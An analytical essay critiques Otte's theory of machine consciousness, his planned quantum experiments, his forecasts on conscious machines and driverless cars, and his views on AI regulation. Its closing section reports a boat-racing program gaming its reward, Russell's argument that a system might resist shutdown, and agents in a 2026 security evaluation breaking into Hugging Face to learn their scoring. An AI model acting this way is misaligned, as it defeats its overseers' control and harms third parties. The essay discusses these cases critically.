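Mirrors are a problem for this account. Someone who looks at a lamp in a mirror sees it behind the glass, where there is only a wall. The light didn't start there, and there is no lamp there for the image to coincide with. In the usual explanation, the brain works out positions from the direction of the incoming light and from differences between the two eyes' images, so we would expect it to make this mistake.

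Otte also says that electrically stimulating a retinal cell doesn't make a bright spot appear in front of the person, and that even a perfect imitation of the nerve signals, fed in just behind the retina, wouldn't do so. The evidence is against him. In 1968 Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin described a blind woman with electrodes on her visual cortex who saw small spots of light at fixed positions in her visual field when they switched on the current. More recently, blind people with retinal implants have used such spots to find and touch a white square on a screen. Nobody has imitated the natural signals perfectly, as Otte's thought experiment requires, but even a crude imitation makes people see lights that seem to be out in the world.

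### Why memristors and not digital chips

On Otte's theory, even a laptop contains elementary mental processes, because quantum effects occur in every transistor. He still doesn't think a laptop could be conscious, because its results don't depend on these effects. Engineers design digital circuits to turn every signal into a clear 0 or 1, so that small fluctuations make no difference. Some chips have digital circuits arranged like a network of nerve cells, and many engineers call these neuromorphic too. Otte grants that such chips are fast and save energy, but says they are as useless for consciousness as any other digital hardware.

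*On the causal efficacy of qualia* (2025) gives a similar reason for doubting that ordinary computers are conscious: a deterministic program leads directly from input to output, with no room for any other influence. The paper says that such a computer might still have a consciousness that affects nothing, but that this is implausible.

Otte's preferred component is the memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. In an analogue network, each resistance can represent the strength of a connection between two artificial nerve cells. The network then exists as a physical object, and, according to Otte, quantum effects in the memristors help to determine its connections. He also accepts quantum computers, which calculate with quantum states, and computers that work with light as candidates. In 2020 he hoped that neuromorphic hardware would recognise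 traffic lights and pedestrians with a tenth of the usual number of artificial neurons, and he imagined a five-euro device in every car.

If a machine qualifies whenever quantum events affect its result, a digital computer can qualify too. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and anyone could connect one to a cheap quantum random number generator. Otte would probably answer that the network must also exist physically, as he says in Jena. He could still use such a generator in a test, by training two copies of a network, one with quantum random numbers and the other with numbers from a formula, and seeing whether the first learns better.

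Otte has also wavered on whether digital machines are excluded. In the 2024 paper, he suggests that ChatGPT might already make marginal use of hypercomplex states, even though it runs on the digital chips he had ruled out. His reason is that it needs less training data than one would expect from its number of adjustable weights. A more ordinary explanation is that the training method tends to find simple solutions. Researchers have found that this often lets even small networks work well with more weights than training examples. These networks run on ordinary computers that give exactly the same result each time the program runs with the same settings, so no hidden influence can be at work.

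Otte thinks that even on the right hardware, machines could have only perception, not feelings. He argues in the keynote that feelings exist because they help living things survive, while a machine isn't alive and has no fixed boundary, since engineers can always attach more parts to it. But in *Maschinenbewusstsein*, he explains perception as taking in information and being able to evaluate it subjectively, and it is hard to see how a machine could evaluate anything subjectively if nothing felt good or bad to it.

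### The experiments he planned

The 2023 Jena slides describe two experiments. The first concerns what Otte calls the small data paradox. He says a person learns to tell cats from dogs with three to five examples, while a deep learning system needs 3,000 to 5,000. He planned to build neural networks on quantum computers and compare them with ordinary ones. The slide lists image classification as one task and the placeholders "XXX" and "YYY" as the other two.

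A child who learns "cat" from five pictures has already spent years looking at things, which makes the comparison with people less striking. If the quantum network did better, that wouldn't show that it was conscious. Quantum computers might learn some tasks from fewer examples for reasons that standard quantum theory explains, and Otte would have to rule those out before attributing the result to hypercomplex states.

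The second experiment would be much more informative. One quantum computer, for example in Germany, would run special calculations while another in the United States ran its own. The two would not be physically connected or entangled. Standard quantum theory predicts that their results will be independent. Otte thinks they might be correlated, because hypercomplex states probably aren't tied to a place. In the 2024 paper, he speculates that what one machine has learned could become implicitly available to another far away.

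Under the no-communication theorem, nobody can use entanglement to send a message. He says his test doesn't conflict with the theorem because his machines aren't entangled. But if the choice of calculation in Germany changed the results in America, people could use the two machines to send messages, possibly faster than light. That would overturn much of physics, so he would first have to rule out more ordinary causes, such as shared control software or too much freedom in choosing which correlations to count.

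As of December 2026, Otte does not appear to have published results from either experiment, or the follow-up papers he promised in 2024, which were to present "Turing tests for consciousness" that measure whether a machine has it. He and V. Otte filed a German patent application for generating and using machine consciousness, which the patent office published in 2020. The office publishes applications before it decides whether to grant a patent, so publication is not evidence that the method works. The research programme on his slides runs until 2028.

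## What did he predict and warn of, and what has happened since?

At the end of the 2020 podcast, Wendland asked how long self-aware machines would take. According to the transcript by Wendland and colleagues, Otte expected neuromorphic computers with first traces of consciousness within two or three years, and said colleagues in the United States or China would build them if his own group couldn't. He thought a machine equal to a human being would take 200 to 300 years and might never be possible.

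### Conscious machines and human-level machines

The three years ended in September 2023, and nobody has yet shown that any computer has traces of consciousness. This wasn't for lack of the hardware Otte had hoped for, analogue memristors. In 2022, Weier Wan and colleagues described in *Nature* a chip called NeuRRAM, which runs neural networks on about three million of them. The chip recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and used little energy, but it was only about as accurate as similar software on a digital computer.

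Otte's other dates are inconsistent. In 2021, the publisher Campus announced in its press text for *Maschinenbewusstsein* that a rudimentary consciousness would "soon" arise in certain machines. In his book for lay people from the same year, Otte wrote only that neural quantum computers might make this possible "one distant day". The publisher may have chosen the more exciting word, but in the published keynote Otte himself estimates that the first computers with demonstrable machine consciousness will be in use by 2030 at the latest, about four years from now, and probably sooner. He has not published the test for machine consciousness that he promised, and without one nobody could tell whether the forecast had come true.

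It is too early to check Otte's prediction of 200 to 300 years, and the reasons he gives don't establish a timescale. He says people overestimate themselves because they think everything now grows exponentially, and forget that the problems are exponentially complicated too. But the human brain is no more complicated now than it was in 2020, so if progress is exponential and continues, it will eventually match that complexity. How soon depends on growth rates that Otte doesn't estimate. He also says he cannot imagine how anyone would build such a machine, but that could be true whether it takes 20 years or 200.

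In the keynote, he predicts that for the next hundred years nobody will be able to build computers that outperform people, "except in special disciplines". The exception makes the forecast very hard to refute. It already covered chess and Go, and since Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026, it would have to cover a good deal of mathematics. If he counts each new success as another special discipline, the forecast can fail only when machines are better than people at nearly everything.

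### Driverless cars

Otte's forecasts about cars are easier to check. In a study read by a carmaker, he wrote that the company's cars drive "completely blind" and would never be fully autonomous with this technology, because they cannot look out. In 2021 he told lay readers that he didn't expect fully autonomous cars on "our roads" in the coming decades, but said this was a personal opinion they need not share. According to Aussiedlerbote's undated *We will not drive fully autonomously*, an English version of a notice for a podcast by the German broadcaster ntv, he ruled out fully autonomous driving for the next 50 years and called AI simply the wrong method.

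Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its driverless taxis in Phoenix to the general public on 8 October 2020, nine days after Otte's conversation with Wendland came out. By March 2026, Waymo was providing 500,000 paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the number of cities at 14. In *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas, all American, and noted that Waymo keeps its fleet sizes secret.

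In the podcast, Otte said he envied Google its quantum computers. He saw running neural networks on such machines as the way to build conscious computers, which he wanted for driving. But Google's sister company got its cars on the road with digital software.

They also crash less than people do. Waymo compared 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026, with the record of human drivers. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. By the company's estimate, that is 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies that its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Injury crashes involving pedestrians fell by 93% and those involving cyclists by 86%. These two figures count especially against Otte's view, because he says a machine needs consciousness for tasks such as noticing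 someone who steps into the road.

Whether his forecast has failed depends on what "fully autonomous" means. Engineers use a scale of five levels, which Otte also presents in his 2021 book. A level 4 car needs no human driver under certain conditions, for example within a mapped part of a city, while a level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. Waymo's taxis are at level 4. In October 2026 its Las Vegas service covered only 24 square miles, and the company hopes to carry its first passengers in Toronto in 2028. Otte's forecast still stands if he meant level 5, and Waymo hasn't refuted it if he meant German roads.

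But the reason he gave, that a car cannot look out at its surroundings, has not held up. Such a car would be as blind on a mapped street in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drive, as on a mountain pass in the Alps. Otte could insist that Waymo's cars are blind and only calculate their surroundings from cameras, lasers and radar. He did tell the carmaker that its cars drove by ear at best. But in that case, being blind in his sense doesn't stop a car from driving more safely than people.

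Waymo explained in 2024 that its cars can ask staff for advice in confusing situations, such as road closures. A staff member answers a question or suggests a path, and the car continues to drive itself. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights that the staff couldn't keep up, and stationary taxis blocked the streets. This supports Otte's warning that learned systems are unreliable in situations far from their training. The use of remote staff doesn't support his claim about seeing, because the car still has to brake for a child by itself.

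On the Jena slides, Otte wrote that a person needs at most 1,000 kilometres to learn to drive, whereas an AI needs over a million and still isn't autonomous. The claim about autonomy was out of date in December 2023, when the public had been riding in driverless taxis for three years. He is right that software needs far more practice. However, like the child with the cat pictures, a learner driver starts with years of practice in seeing, and is still much more likely to crash than an experienced driver. Each person also has to learn to drive separately, whereas a company can copy what one car has learned to all the others. Slow learning makes the software expensive to develop, but it doesn't limit how well the software can eventually drive.

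Results from a recent exam also fit Otte's claim in the keynote that seeing and thinking are completely different processes, and that mathematics can approximate thinking much more easily than seeing. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They built the exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

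But the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. If the 73% also applies to them, they got only about 1.5% to 3% of the questions wrong because of visual mistakes. That contradicts Otte if he means that software can't work out what is in a picture, but if he means that it experiences nothing while doing so, no exam score could prove him wrong. When Kelly and colleagues required the same models to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed questions, the models' average fell to 86%. This supports Otte's warning in Jena that naive faith in the infallibility of software AI is dangerous.

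### The end of the hype

In the published keynote, Otte says that a major AI hype is nearing its end. He contrasts AI's successes in banking, industry and social media with driving and mobile robotics, where he says it has not succeeded in more than ten years of attempts. Because the book came out in 2025, a reader could easily take this for a comment on the ChatGPT boom.

Otte probably wrote most of the text around 2022. He heads his list of references "only until 2022" and never mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November of that year. The University of Luxembourg's *The Ends of the Humanities* describes a 2022 conference on the humanities and the rise of AI at the World Expo in Dubai, part of the same series as Otte's keynote. He probably spoke there.

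People watching the car industry had reason to agree with him in October 2022, when Ford and Volkswagen gave up on Argo AI, the company they had paid to develop self-driving cars. But his forecast was very badly timed for AI in general. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users about two months after its release, and the largest boom in the history of AI followed.

The boom may still end in a crash, but that alone wouldn't prove Otte's claim that the technology itself has reached limits no effort can remove. Internet shares collapsed in 2000 because investors had paid too much for them, and people went on to use the internet more than ever. To prove his claim, Otte would need tasks on which software stops improving, and his main example was driving.

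### The uses he wants to forbid

Otte's warnings are mostly about what people do with AI. He told Wendland that today's learning systems are already a reason to worry, and named face recognition, credit checks and software meant to detect crimes before they happen. In Jena he added excessive surveillance and a society run like a factory. In the 2021 book he also warns that more and more lay people use AI without knowing how wrong it can be, and so produce masses of false results, which he calls "fake science".

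Otte says that how dangerous AI is depends on the field in which it is used, just as the same blade is useful as a scalpel and dangerous as a knife. He has nothing against a conscious machine in a car or in a robot that helps old people, but asks whether anyone wants one in a combat robot. He concludes that ordinary people can't argue about the mathematics, but can and must say in which fields they will allow AI. He encourages his readers not to put up with uses they find wrong.

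Otte would reject AI wherever it directly affects people, for example where it decides who goes to prison or gets an operation. Taken literally, that is far too broad, because it would rule out self-driving cars, which Otte wants to see improved. A car that decides whether to brake affects a pedestrian more directly than a credit score affects a borrower. He presumably means formal decisions about a person's rights or treatment.

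Wendland showed Otte a pyramid of five risk levels, with bans at the top, from a 2019 report by the German government's Data Ethics Commission, and he called it the right approach. The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a similar structure. It bans some uses and allows those it classes as high-risk if companies meet duties such as testing and human oversight.

| Otte's concern | Treatment in the AI Act |
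|---|---|
| Crime prediction | Ban on predicting a person's crimes from profiling or personality traits alone |
| Surveillance | Ban on live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as terrorist threats |
| Credit scoring | High-risk |
| Prison | No general ban; tools that help judges apply the law are high-risk |
| Operations | No general ban; systems that rank emergency patients are high-risk |
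| Combat robots | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

The EU's AI Act bans much less than Otte would. Where he wants no algorithm at all, it usually allows one under human supervision. The bans have applied since February 2025. Many of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them a few days before. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026), they will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendment also bans apps that create fake nude images, with effect from 2 December 2026. Other laws add some restrictions, for example on credit scoring. Data protection law restricts automated decisions, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a score from the German credit agency Schufa counts as one if lenders rely heavily on it.

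Wendland also asked what use European bans are if researchers move elsewhere. Otte replied that the EU should forbid what it doesn't want on its own territory and talk to other countries, but not act as the world's policeman. A year later he wrote that humanity should develop binding laws for AI and enforce them worldwide. A treaty between many countries would reconcile the two positions, because no single power would police the rest.

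He also told Wendland that everyone is responsible for both the direct and indirect effects of what they do. This principle is stricter than the AI Act, which doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems they may not sell at home. Otte didn't discuss such exports, but it is hard to see how he could approve of these.

Campus reports that Otte considers joining machines to human cells the greatest harm AI researchers could ever do to society. In Jena he spoke of new risks to humanity from AI machines enriched with biological cells. His theory suggests a reason, since he holds that only living things can have feelings and a will, and living cells might give a machine both. Machines containing human cells already exist. In March 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling a computer with lab-grown human nerve cells, though as far as anyone knows, it is very far from having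 a will of its own.

However, this warning conflicts with his own rule that only the field of use matters. By that rule, he should ask what a machine with living cells is for. Implants that connect electronics to nerve cells already allow deaf people to hear, and he can hardly consider those a disaster.

### Goals without a will

Otte tells lay readers that they needn't fear AI itself, only its owners. In the keynote he says it is completely absurd to think that AI systems want to rise above humanity, and he suspects that large manufacturers profit from this fear. He argues that software can't want power because it has no will.

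But a system can pursue a goal without wanting anything. A chess program has no desire to win, yet it still picks moves that help it win. A learning system's goal depends on what its developers reward, which may differ from what they intended. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never completed the race.

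Stuart Russell, whose textbook Otte recommends to his readers, draws a more worrying conclusion. He points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if someone has switched it off. A capable system might therefore resist being switched off, simply because staying on helps with almost any task.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR (August 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation calculated their scores. Otte could reply that the agents wanted nothing, and that OpenAI is responsible because people trained them, set the task and failed to contain them. He makes the same point when he tells readers to fear the owners. He could add that he has always expected learned systems to go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

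That is a good answer to who is to blame, but it is less helpful for prevention, because the owner didn't choose this harm and almost any public would allow security evaluations as a field of use. Lawmakers also have to consider what a system can do and how well its owner can control it. The AI Act partly does this. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever their customers use the models for.
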